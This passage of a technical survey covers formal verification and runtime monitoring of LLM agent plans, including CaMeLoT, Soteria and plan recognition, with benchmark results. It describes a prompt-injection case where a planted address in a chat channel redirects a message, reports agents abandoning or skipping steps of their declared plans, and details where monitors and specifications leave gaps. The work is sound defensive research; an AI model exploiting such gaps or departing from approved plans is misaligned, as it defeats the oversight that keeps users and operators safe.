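| Preconditions | none | The file must exist before redact or send |
| Effects | none | Collect adds personal data, and redact removes it |
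| Safety rule | none | No sending while the file holds personal data |

The word "and" has two readings. If it means "and then", the only linearisation is collect, redact, send, so a safety check accepts the plan. If it means only that both steps come after collecting, redacting and sending can happen in either order. The check then rejects the plan, because collect, send, redact is also a linearisation and it breaks the rule. Writing "redact it before sending it" would remove the ambiguity.

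Translation errors that can hide violations are more dangerous than those that only cause false alarms. If the translator leaves out an ordering or a precondition, the translated plan allows more executions than the agent intended. The check may then raise a false alarm, but it still finds every real violation. Leaving out an effect can hide a violation. For example, if the translation doesn't record that collect adds personal data, "personal" is never true, and even the sequence collect, send passes the check. An invented ordering can also hide a violation. A cautious translator would therefore add an ordering only where the wording requires it, and would take effects from human-written descriptions of each tool.

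### Prose plans as transition systems

In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate prose plans into Kripke structures. A Kripke structure consists of states, one or more initial states, the transitions between states, and the facts true in each state. For the plan "collect, redact, send", the structure is a chain of the four states the plan passes through.

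The translation turns each fact into a variable that is true or false, and adds a variable called "stage" to keep the actions in order. An action's preconditions become conditions on the changes it makes. The language model also writes the goal as a formula in linear temporal logic, F(goal), where F means "eventually". The model checker NuSMV then searches for an execution that violates the formula.

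The plans came from PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems described in prose. Its original task includes explaining why a plan fails, but Ramani and colleagues asked only whether each plan was valid. Each model was given one worked example. For comparison, the models also judged the plans without translation. The last column below is derived from the precision reported in the paper.

| Model | Method | No usable translation | Accuracy on the rest | Share of accepted plans that were invalid |
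|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Translation and NuSMV | 34.61% | 52.06% | 40.81% |
| GPT-4o | Direct judgement | none | 80.37% | 3.00% |
| GPT-5 | Translation and NuSMV | 6.87% | 95.89% | 0.56% |
| GPT-5 | Direct judgement | none | 99.59% | 0.35% |

If we count the unusable translations as errors, the accuracy of the formal route falls to about 34% for GPT-4o and 89% for GPT-5. Both models were more accurate and faster when they judged the plans directly. But the formal route produces a model and a formula that people can inspect, and a verdict that follows from them with certainty. This is less useful if nobody inspects them. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's translation passed verification without fully reflecting the plan.

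Translating an agent's plan would be harder in two respects. PlanBench's descriptions spell out the preconditions and effects of every action, but the sentence about the client report doesn't. Every formula in the experiment also had the form F(goal), so the experiment didn't test whether a model can write a safety rule. For Report, the rule about personal data would need something like G(stage = send → ¬personal), where G means "always".

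The encoding may also be too lenient. As described, it seems to treat an action whose precondition is false as having no effect and move on to the next stage. The plan "redact, collect, redact, send" would then reach its goal, even though the first redact is impossible because no file exists yet.

### Language models that write hierarchies

A Kripke structure for one plan contains no methods, so it can't be used to check what a hierarchy allows. In *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can write the hierarchy as well. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash descriptions of 2,270 PlanBench problems and had it fill in a Markdown template, once for an ordinary planning model in PDDL and once for a hierarchical model in HDDL. A parser extracted the parts from the completed template, a program wrote the planning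 files, and a planner searched for a plan.

| Stage reached | PDDL | HDDL |
|---|---|---|
| The parser could read the answer | 757 (33.35%) | 903 (39.78%) |
| The planner could load the files | 461 (20.31%) | 30 (1.32%) |
| The planner found a plan | 401 (17.67%) | 17 (0.75%) |

Gemini followed the template about equally well for PDDL and hierarchical models, but 61% of the readable PDDL models loaded in the planner, compared with 3% of the readable hierarchical ones. Results also varied a lot between domains. The parser could read none of the 600 hierarchical models for Blocksworld, a domain about stacking blocks, but it could read 423 of the 600 for the Mystery domain.

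Part of the difference comes from PlanBench. Its descriptions define the actions but contain no compound tasks or methods, and they state goals as conditions to achieve. Gemini therefore had to invent a hierarchy, whereas the translator of an agent's plan would at least find subtasks in the text. Gemini also had only one attempt, with no error messages, and it is far behind current models. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of how often a model would fail today, though it is good evidence that hierarchies are harder to write than flat models under the same conditions.

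One of the errors that Puerta-Merino and colleagues describe, finding a plan for the wrong problem, doesn't depend on the model's age. The system reports a failure if the parser can't read an answer, the planner can't load the files, or no plan exists, but it doesn't detect this error. In their example, a method for moving a block to the table lacks the subtask that takes the block off the stack, and the planner returns an incomplete plan without reporting an error. Similarly, if a translator left redact out of with-redaction, the method would be the same as direct. The files would still load, and the planner would return collect, send.

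Two different models can describe the same problem equally well, so a model that differs from a correct reference may also be correct. For classical planning, *Planetarium* (2024) therefore tests whether two problem descriptions are equivalent, but it covers only three domains. It found that 94.4% of GPT-4o's translations looked valid and 24.8% were correct. Dantas and colleagues, who consider specification the bottleneck in making agents safe, report that 24.8% to 34.2% of translations were correct on one benchmark. Exact tests still cover few domains. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), three of the six classical domains have an equivalence test, and the other three allow only a comparison of structure. Puerta-Merino and colleagues want a benchmark that pairs prose with correct HTN models.

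### A plan written as code

If an agent writes its plan as a program, a checker can read the order of steps and the data flow from the code, so much less needs to be translated. CaMeL, Google DeepMind's defence against malicious instructions hidden in data, already makes agents do this. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text, such as emails, and has no access to tools. CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens, and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before the first call.

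Their program, also named CaMeLoT, turns the code into a transition system, in which states are points in the program and transitions are steps between them. An if-statement becomes branches that later merge. At a loop, the system can repeat the loop or exit it, so the number of states stays finite however often the loop runs. Each state records which tool the plan calls at that point and which tools it has already called.

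CaMeLoT also labels every value with its provenance. From most to least trusted, the labels are "trusted" for constants in the code, "user" for values from the request, "untrusted" for the output of outside tools, and "qllm" for the output of the quarantined model. A value computed from several others gets the least trusted of their labels.

In one example, the agent has to message Bob, whose address is somewhere in a chat channel.

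| State | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the channel | The messages are "untrusted" |
| 1 | Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address | The address is "qllm" |
| 2 | Send the message to that address | The recipient is tainted |

Anyone who can post in the channel could plant a false address. The policy against this is

AG(call_send_direct_message ⇒ recipient_trusted).

The policy is written in computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic that distinguishes what happens on every path (A) from what happens on some path (E). AG means "in every state on every path". The model checker nuXmv finds that the plan violates the policy and returns a counterexample, a path to state 2, where the plan sends the message and the recipient is tainted. CaMeLoT turns the counterexample into prose feedback and prompts the privileged model for a better plan. It repeats the check until a plan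 passes or it reaches the repair limit.

The agent in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5 wherever a model wrote the plan.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with CaMeL | 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a security benchmark | Both failed at 22 tasks and agreed on 59 of the other 75 |
| Unsafe plans written by hand | One plan for handling a security alert, with seven unsafe variants | CaMeLoT rejected all seven, a simplified CaMeL one |
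| Unsafe plans written by a model | Four plans from careless requests, such as one to skip an approval | CaMeLoT rejected all four, CaMeL none |
| Rules taken from requests or policies | 20 rules, each with a correct and a violating plan | CaMeLoT accepted every correct plan and rejected every violating one |

The AgentDojo runs contained no attacks, so they measured agreement, not security. With repair switched off except for unsupported code, CaMeLoT still blocked 24 of the 97 tasks. CaMeL blocked 26. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules for the security alerts because CaMeL can't express them, so CaMeL's poor result there was expected. CaMeLoT, in turn, fully covers only 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. Most of the others depend on facts that exist only at run time, such as who can currently read a file.

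For Report, the plan might be:

```
data = collect("November")
clean = redact(data)
send(clean, client)
```

Python runs the lines in order, which removes the ambiguity of "and". A policy that redaction must precede sending, AG(call_send ⇒ redact_called), accepts this plan. But it also accepts a version whose last line is `send(data, client)`, which redacts the data and then sends the original. Provenance doesn't help, because both values are tool outputs and CaMeLoT, which treats tools as black boxes, has no record that `redact` removes personal data. An HTN action would list this in its effects.

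CaMeLoT also ignores the conditions of if-statements. If the plan calls redact only when a test finds personal data, the transition system still includes a path that skips redact regardless of the test, so CaMeLoT rejects a plan that may be safe. One of the security rules, "no isolation until confirmation", is written as A[¬isolate U confirm]. In CTL this formula also requires the confirmation to happen eventually, so a plan that neither isolates nor confirms would fail.

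### Catching errors in a translation

A program can test whether a formula is grammatical, and most systems do this. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) describes testing whether a formula has the right meaning as an open challenge. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model asked to find errors in planning domains was 55% accurate, close to guessing. Current models are probably better at this, but a checker that relies on a model's judgement gives no stronger guarantee than that judgement does.

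**Validation by people.** Few users can read temporal logic, so they need another way to check a formula. According to *claimcheck* (2026), the tools nl2spec and ARTEMIS show users partial translations, or executions on which two candidate formulas differ, and let them accept or reject each one. For Report, the system could ask whether the agent may send the file before redacting it, which users can answer without knowing what a linearisation is.

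Most evidence on how well people check translations comes from ordinary languages. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes a study in which 52 users became more confident after seeing their text translated back into their own language, but their translations didn't improve. In another study, physicians checked medication instructions, and back-translation exposed a critical error more often than an automatic quality estimate did. A back-translated plan could therefore help a reviewer notice a missing redaction, but also make the reviewer too confident in the rest of the plan.

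**Agreement between translations.** Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. A solver then tested whether the translations of each requirement were logically equivalent, and for 12 requirements they weren't. One of the 12 gave a temperature range without making clear whether the limits, 33°C and 40°C, were allowed, and the solver returned those two temperatures as the values on which the translations differed. After the model rewrote the 12 requirements, all translations of each one agreed.

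This shows that the new wording is clear, but the model may have chosen a meaning that the author didn't intend, so Hall and Eiers have the user review the final text. The method also depends on the model's answers varying. If the model always reads "and" as "and then", five translations of the sentence about the client report will agree, and the check will miss the other reading. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless et al., 2025) describes a commercial service for company policies that uses the same kind of cross-check, and reports soundness above 99%.

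A program can also check a formula with a round trip, translating it back into prose, translating that prose into a second formula, and comparing the two. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. At first, the formulas matched for between 45% and 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the body of law. When they didn't match, a model identified the faulty step and repaired only that one. This raised the share to between 79% and 86%, and to 91% and 95% when Claude diagnosed GPT-5.2's errors.

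A match is encouraging but proves little about any single rule. Amrollahi and colleagues compared each original rule with its back-translation, using a separate model that judges whether one text implies another. About 16% of the rules with matching formulas still appeared to have changed in meaning. Rules whose formulas didn't match appeared to have changed 1.4 to 2.5 times as often. The separate model also makes mistakes, particularly on legal text. *claimcheck* cites a comparison on mathematical statements in which a round trip scored 0.65 on a combined measure of precision and recall, and the competing method scored 0.85.

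A round trip can't find an omission made in the first translation and carried through the rest. If the first formula leaves out redact, so does the back-translation, and the second formula matches the first. A round trip can also hide the ambiguity of "and", because once the first translation has fixed an order, the back-translation will probably say "then". Independent translations of the original sentence might expose the ambiguity. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) proposes checking clause by clause that everything in the text appears in the formula, and vice versa. This targets omissions more directly, though a model still has to decide whether two clauses correspond.

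**Deliberate errors.** Hall and Eiers also use the solver to check whether each requirement can be broken at all. The same check would catch the missing effect of collect. If no sequence of actions can ever break the rule about personal data, either the tools are perfectly safe or the translation has left something out. In a further test, they introduced 256 faults into the requirements, such as a wrong limit, and their comparison detected 249. A developer could test a plan translator similarly by deleting "redact it" from the sentence and translating again. If the verdict is still "safe", the translator or the rule is at fault.

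**Required formats.** CaMeLoT can take extra rules from the user's request. The model chooses from ten forms, such as "b only after a", and fills in the tool names. A program then rejects unknown names and writes the CTL formula. Nikolaou and colleagues compared this method with having models write CTL directly for the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

| Method | Tasks with only well-formed rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct CTL | 12 |
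| GPT-4.1 mini, direct CTL | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct CTL | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct CTL | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed forms | 97 |

The fixed forms gained Haiku, the weakest model, only one task. They also don't make the rules correct. Every rule was well formed, yet Haiku identified exactly the right set of required actions on only 85 tasks. Crediting it for actions that the request made conditional raises the count to 88.

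A plan format works best when it leaves the agent little to describe. The agent could name actions from a fixed list and give their order and the method each belongs to. Developers would supply the preconditions and effects of those actions, as they do in ChatHTN. The agent could still name the wrong action, but it could no longer omit the fact that collecting data adds personal data.

### Whether agents follow the plans they write

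Even a correct translation describes only the declared plan. Oota and colleagues found that agents in a generic loop often abandon that plan, especially when it is hierarchical. On three of the four benchmarks, agents typically kept the structure of fewer than 25% of hierarchical plans.

These figures are rough because deciding whether an action carries out a prose step is a kind of translation. Two people who independently judged 100 runs agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The program that produced the figures agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other.

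An executor that enforces the order of a plan's steps doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes them. On ALFWorld, where hierarchical plans averaged 10 to 13 steps, agents completed about 80% to 85% of the steps within the allowed budget but finished the whole plan in only 30% to 41% of tasks. If a plan's last step is to delete a temporary copy of personal data, a check that assumes the agent completes the plan would be wrong most of the time at these rates.

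Agents also depart from plans that developers give them. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. All the models except Devstral-small tended to skip reproducing the bug. When Liu and colleagues removed that phase from the plan, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often did it anyway. When they moved it after the patch, Devstral-small often kept to the original order.

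The measurement is more reliable here than in the study by Oota and colleagues. Two people and the program agreed almost perfectly on each action's phase, presumably because four broad phases are easier to tell apart than the steps of a free-form plan. When the plan was repeated every five steps, all four models solved more problems. Compliance improved for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the other three. On a harder benchmark, compliance was 13% lower on average.

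Neither study included the strongest current models. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) gives examples of the same behaviour in research agents, including one that submitted its final answer without the systematic checks it had planned. The phases that agents carried out unasked matter as much for safety as the ones they skipped, because they show that leaving an action out of a plan doesn't stop an agent from taking it.

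### Working back from actions to tasks

A declared plan may not match what an agent does, so a checker can also start from the actions. Plan recognition takes the first few actions of an unknown plan and infers which task they belong to and how the plan might continue. Verification is the simpler case, in which the whole plan and usually the task are known.

*Using Earley Parser for Recognizing Totally Ordered Hierarchical Plans* (Pantůčková and Barták, 2023) adapts a top-down parser. The parser keeps a list of methods that could explain the actions so far, with a dot in each to mark how far the plan has got. When the next subtask is compound, the parser adds that task's methods to the list. If it is an action and matches the observed one, the parser moves the dot past it. When a method is complete, the parser moves the dot past the corresponding task in the method one level up. For Report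 with its two original methods, the list develops as follows.

| Actions observed | Methods that remain possible |
|---|---|
| none | • collect redact send; • collect send |
| collect | collect • redact send; collect • send |
| collect, redact | collect redact • send |

After collect, the agent may be following either method. Once it calls redact, only with-redaction remains, and the parser can predict send.

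If the observed actions don't yet complete a task, the parser adds one unknown action at a time until some task covers the whole sequence. It then checks preconditions and other constraints, which the grammar doesn't include. An earlier recogniser tried every action that might be executable at each new position, so its running time grew exponentially with the number of unobserved actions. The new parser tries only continuations that the methods allow. Pantůčková and Barták report that it is much faster than the earlier one and about as fast as an approach that translates recognition problems into planning problems. The new parser requires total order and doesn't support empty methods.

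A safety monitor would need every explanation that remains possible, not just the first one the parser finds. After collect alone, the shortest completion is collect, send, so the parser would attribute the agent's behaviour to the unsafe method even if the agent was about to redact. With every explanation available, the monitor could raise an alarm when all of them lead to a violation.

Recognition needs a library of methods as input. Without one, a recogniser can't tell whether collect and redact belong to one task or to two, or whether a task is complete. It can therefore only find a decomposition that people have already written down and that fits the actions, not recover the one the language model used. The system could run the recogniser on a flat list of proposed tool calls to build a decomposition tree before the agent acts, but only if the library covers what the agent plans to do.

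A library of approved methods also can't identify a harmful goal. If an agent collects a file and uploads it to a public server, but no method includes uploading, the recogniser finds no task that explains the actions. That is a reason to stop the agent, but it doesn't show what the agent is doing. The recogniser could identify a leak only if somebody had written a method for leaking data, and an agent could still leak data in a way nobody had thought of.

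## Verifying a hierarchical plan before any tool is called

Like CaMeLoT, *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks a formal plan against a company's rules before the agent calls any tool. A language model builds each plan partly from reusable sub-plans, and a program verifier tries to prove that the plan follows the rules. A monitor then checks every tool call while the agent runs. In the paper's tests, the monitor improved safety more than the proofs did.

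### Contracts, policies and plans

A tool contract covers a single call and consists of a precondition on the tool's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs. For example, a payment tool may require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number.

A policy specification covers the whole sequence of calls. One airline rule says that an agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the customer hasn't flown any part of it. As a formula, this is

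∀c: Cancel-Resv. ∃c′: No-Flown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.rid = c.rid ∧ c′.result = true.

Every call that cancels a reservation must come after a flown-status check that returned "true" for the same reservation. A specification can also require a value to come from a particular tool. For example, a refund must depend on data from a reservation lookup, so the agent can't make up the amount.

A language model drafts the contracts and specifications from the company's policy document and the tools' descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the formulas and add missing ones. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 specifications.

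The human check is necessary. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a 26-billion-parameter model extracted rules from two of the same policies, and 29 of the 79 airline rules and 7 of the 53 retail rules had structural defects. One rule blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate customers, until the agent had authenticated the customer. A program can find such defects by comparing the rules with the tools' inputs, but it can't find errors in what the rules mean.

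A plan in Soteria is a guarded transition system, a graph whose nodes are the stages of a procedure. Each transition between stages performs at most one action and may have a guard, a condition that must be true before the agent can take that transition. The plan ends in an accepting state if the task succeeds, or in a halting state if the agent can't safely continue. The model writes the plan in a small Python-like language.

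Guards let the verifier use the conditions on branches, which the checker by Nikolaou and colleagues ignores. For example, the verifier can prove that a plan is safe if the plan skips redaction only when a test finds no personal data.

### A cancellation plan with a missing check

Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel reservation RES123. In a simplified version of the airline policy, the agent must check the flown status first and may cancel only within 24 hours of booking. The model writes this plan:

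```
LOOKUP        resv = Get-Resv(rid)              → CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE     hrs = Hours-Diff(resv.ts, time)   → CHECK_RULES
CHECK_RULES   if hrs <= 24                      → DO_CANCEL
              else                              → NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL     res = Cancel-Resv(rid, reason)    → DONE
```

DONE is an accepting state and NOT_PERMITTED a halting one. For each state s, the verifier computes a symbolic state Σ(s), a formula that describes everything the plan's variables could be when the agent arrives there. A transition with guard g passes on

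δ(Σ(s) ∧ g),

where δ adds what the action guarantees. If several transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". It also keeps a log of every call that a specification mentions.

| State | Known on arrival | Cancel-Resv calls | No-Flown calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOKUP | rid is a valid reservation ID | 0 | 0 |
| CHECK_AGE | also the postcondition of Get-Resv | 0 | 0 |
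| CHECK_RULES | also the postcondition of Hours-Diff | 0 | 0 |
| DO_CANCEL | also hrs ≤ 24 | 0 | 0 |
| NOT_PERMITTED | as in CHECK_RULES, and hrs > 24 | 0 | 0 |
| DONE | as in DO_CANCEL, and the postcondition of Cancel-Resv | 1 | 0 |

The verifier then has three things to prove.

| Check | What it must prove | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Σ(s) ∧ g implies the precondition of the tool | The plan may call a tool with invalid inputs |
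| Progress | Σ(s) is satisfiable, and implies that at least one guard is true | A state is unreachable, or the agent can get stuck |
| Policy | Every specification holds for the logs at every terminal state | Some path through the plan breaks a rule |

The plan passes the progress check because every booking satisfies either hrs ≤ 24 or hrs > 24. Without the "else" branch, it would fail because the agent would have no next step for a booking made 30 hours ago.

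The plan fails the policy check at DONE. The formula requires a flown-status check before a cancellation, but the log there contains one cancellation and the log of flown-status checks is empty. Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria uses, reports the failed formula before the agent calls any tool. The same formula holds at NOT_PERMITTED because nothing has been cancelled.

The formula requires No-Flown to return "true", so a repaired plan must call it, check the result, and halt if the customer has already flown.

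Soteria returns the failed check to the model with advice for that type of error, and the model may retry up to eight times. *FormalJudge* (2026) offers separate evidence that such feedback helps. Agents that received feedback from Dafny improved from 70.7% to 99.8% accuracy over three rounds, while feedback from language model judges produced no improvement. If no plan passes every check, Soteria still lets the agent start work with the one that came closest, and warns it about the specifications Soteria couldn't prove.

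To check where values come from, the verifier records which tools' results contributed to each variable. This would catch an error in Report that the policies in CaMeLoT missed, where the agent redacts the data but then sends the original. A specification could rule this out by requiring that the file passed to `send` depend on the output of `redact`. But a file that combined the redacted text with the original would still pass, because `redact` contributed to it.

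The proofs assume that the tools' contracts are correct. They also require plans without cycles, so a plan can't repeat a step until the customer is satisfied. Even for an acyclic plan, Dafny may fail to find a proof within its limit of ten seconds per state.

### Rules that span several sub-plans

Handling a customer's request to cancel a reservation and get a refund takes two standard procedures. Soteria stores each as a sub-plan with its own contract, and a parent plan can call the sub-plan like a tool. The contract for Cancel requires a valid reservation ID and guarantees that the reservation is either cancelled or unchanged.

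When Soteria verifies the parent plan, it checks that each sub-plan's precondition holds and assumes its postcondition afterwards, without examining the calls inside. This keeps the proof small, but a contract about inputs and outputs doesn't record which tools the sub-plan called. According to the appendix, Soteria verifies each plan separately against its own specifications, starting with an empty log.

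This is sufficient for 93 of the 98 specifications, which either restrict a single call or require other calls before or after it. If every sub-plan meets such a rule on its own, any sequence of them does too, because adding more calls can't remove the required ones. The disadvantage is that sub-plans may repeat calls. For example, a sub-plan that changes a flight has to look up the reservation even if its parent has just done so.

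The remaining five specifications can fail when Soteria combines plans. One requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to check the flown status before transferring the customer to a human. Suppose a sub-plan called Compensate looks up a reservation, finds the customer ineligible for compensation and halts. The parent plan then transfers the customer.

Compensate passes because it contains no transfer, and the parent passes because its own log contains no lookup, yet together they break the rule. The monitor checks the actual sequence of calls and would block the transfer, but only after the agent has started work.

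Program verification researchers have studied this limitation. *Towards Trace-based Deductive Verification (Tech Report)* (2022) explains that preconditions and postconditions can't describe events during a procedure, and proposes specifying the sequence of events instead. *Context-aware Trace Contracts* (2023) extends contracts to cover what must happen before a procedure starts and after it ends. Such a contract for Compensate could record that it performs a lookup without a flown-status check, and the verifier could then reject the parent.

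### What happens during execution

Soteria shows the agent its plan as a flowchart and removes branches as results arrive. For example, if Hours-Diff returns 26, Soteria removes the branch that cancels the reservation. The flowchart only guides the agent, which can still call any tool.

Before each call, the monitor tests the tool's precondition. It then adds the proposed call to the sequence so far and evaluates the relevant specifications. Because the monitor works with actual values, these checks need no theorem proving, and they take very little time compared with the language model. If a tool's result violates its postcondition, the run stops, because the proofs relied on that postcondition.

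When the monitor blocks a call, the flowchart shows the agent what remains of the plan. Unlike the HTN repair algorithms, Soteria doesn't search for a repaired plan at this point. If no suitable branch is left, the model has to find another way to continue, and the monitor checks its new calls too.

He and colleagues also describe a strict mode, which accepts only fully verified plans and allows only the calls permitted by the plan's current state. This mode would block a harmless lookup of another reservation, even if the customer asked for it. The evaluation used the default mode, in which the monitor guarantees conformance.

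In a conversation, Soteria writes a new plan after each message from the customer, so only the first plan is certain to come before any tool call. According to Dantas and colleagues, static analysis cannot verify plans that agents generate at run time in response to what they observe. Soteria partly avoids this problem by including branches for future results in its plans and verifying each new plan. But because the verifier's logs are empty, the monitor has to check rules that span several messages.

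### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve files, documents and command lines. They tested four models, with one attempt per task and low reasoning effort where that setting was available.

One of the four baselines had no guardrail, and the other three checked actions as the agent ran. NeMo Guardrails uses a language model to judge each call, AgentSpec applies formal rules, and Agent Behavioral Contracts tests preconditions and invariants. In the table, "success" means the agent completed the task without breaking a specification. The two baseline columns give the best result among the four baselines, and the last column compares Soteria's cost with the unguarded agent's.

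| Benchmark | Model | Baseline: completed | Baseline: success | Soteria: success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | GPT-5.4-mini | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 4.0 |
| Airline | Gemini 3 Flash | 56.0% | 36.0% | 62.0% | 6.7 |
| Airline | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% | 1.7 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% | 2.5 |
| Retail | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 4.3 |
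| Retail | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.1% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 4.3 |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.6% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 2.6 |
| Retail | Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 1.7 |
| Toolathlon | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.6% | 2.3% | 11.6% | 0.7 |
| Toolathlon | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.3% | 2.3% | 16.3% | 0.2 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9% | 4.7% | 9.3% | 0.2 |
| Toolathlon | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% | 0.4 |

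Soteria broke no specification in any run, while no baseline exceeded 93% conformance. Repeated planning raised its cost in conversations, but on Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, it cost less than the unguarded agent.

Soteria's gains on Toolathlon depend on whether one counts tasks completed in runs that broke a specification. With both Claude models, a baseline completed more tasks than Soteria, but more than half of those runs broke a specification. The most common violations were procedural, such as writing a file without reading it back, so whether Soteria did better with these models depends on how much those rules matter.

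The largest gain, for Opus on retail tasks, may partly reflect a weak baseline. The unguarded agent often collected all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human instead of making the change. Vellum's *Claude Opus 4.6 vs 4.5 Benchmarks (Explained)* reports 91.9% for the same model and benchmark, presumably with different settings, so Soteria's plan seems to have restored an ability the model already had.

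Chance can also affect results when each task is attempted only once. He et al. repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a limit of three retries. Soteria succeeded on 50.8% of tasks and AgentSpec on 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The difference in conformance was clearer, with Soteria at 100% and AgentSpec at 91.2%.

### Proofs, sub-plans and the monitor

To measure the effect of each part of Soteria, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row below shows the unguarded agent from the main test.

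| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 34% | 29 | 28% | 25 |
| Plan without verification | 44% | 13 | 32% | 27 |
| Verification added | 46% | 10 | 32% | 24 |
| Sub-plans added | 50% | 12 | 38% | 22 |
| Monitor added | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification prevented only three violations for each model, leaving 10 for one and 24 for the other. The monitor removed all the violations that remained after the sub-plans and also produced the largest rise in success.

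Sub-plans made verification much easier. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed every check within eight retries, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share that passed on the first attempt rose from 23.3% to 48.5%, and the median plan shrank from 11 states to 8. The failures that remained with sub-plans were mostly syntax errors, while many plans without them kept breaking specifications and needed a redesign.

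GPT-5.4-mini still committed 12 violations with sub-plans, although nearly all of these plans passed verification. Most of the violations probably occurred when the agent departed from a verified plan, which may explain why verification prevented so few.

He and colleagues argue that plans add foresight and recovery. A monitor can block a cancellation that lacks an earlier check, but it detects an omitted action only when the agent tries to finish. If a rule requires the agent to read a file after writing it, the verifier can confirm before the agent acts that every path through the plan includes the reading step. The plan also gives a blocked agent something to do next, which may explain why success rose so much when the monitor and the plan were used together.

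The ablation doesn't test the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell from it how much of the final result depends on planning. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor that works without a plan, Agent-C, in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. It checks each proposed call against temporal rules and makes the model try again if the call breaks one. It reached 100% conformance, and it can also enforce rules about what must happen later. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, success on the older τ-bench rose by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

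Full conformance therefore doesn't require a verified plan. Soteria's gains over its best baselines on airline and retail tasks were larger than Agent-C's, at 7 to 43.9 points, so planning may well help agents complete tasks. But the two evaluations used different models and benchmark versions, and He and colleagues didn't include Agent-C among their baselines.

A monitor also needs complete records. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), human reviewers confirmed 11 forbidden database changes in airline and retail conversations. A language model judge approved at least 10 of them, while a simple comparison of expected and actual changes caught all 11. Yet three kinds of run-time gate did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the summary given to the gates omitted the order's status or the customer's authentication, so the gates rejected valid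 requests. Soteria's monitor reads the full record of calls instead of a summary.

### What full conformance covers

Soteria's score of 100% measures conformance to the same specifications that its monitor enforces. He and colleagues also corrected some specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. Revising specifications this way is sensible when preparing a system for use, but the score then can't show whether they capture the policy.

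Yu and colleagues call this kind of measurement circular and tested their gate with separately written rules. The share of data-changing calls that broke these rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on retail tasks. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two policy clauses that the gate's rules didn't cover.

Soteria's published formulas have similar gaps.

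| Policy | Specification | What still counts as conforming |
|---|---|---|
| An insured customer may cancel for a reason the insurance covers | The reservation has insurance | Cancelling an insured reservation for any reason |
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delay | The amount is either $100 or $50 per passenger | Paying $100 per passenger for a delay |
| An order must be pending when the agent modifies it | An earlier lookup showed that it was pending | Trying to modify an order that the agent has since cancelled |
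| The customer must confirm a change first | none | Making a change without confirmation |

The pending-order rule has the same weakness as HDDL's semantics for method preconditions, because a condition that was true earlier may no longer hold. In the retail benchmark, the tools reject a change to a cancelled order, but other tools might not.

The lack of a confirmation rule is more serious. That rule accounted for 61% of the blocks by Yu and colleagues' gate on airline tasks and 84% on retail tasks. Soteria's formulas refer only to tool calls, so they can't refer to a customer's "yes". Kamath and colleagues solved this by adding a tool that only records the customer's approval.

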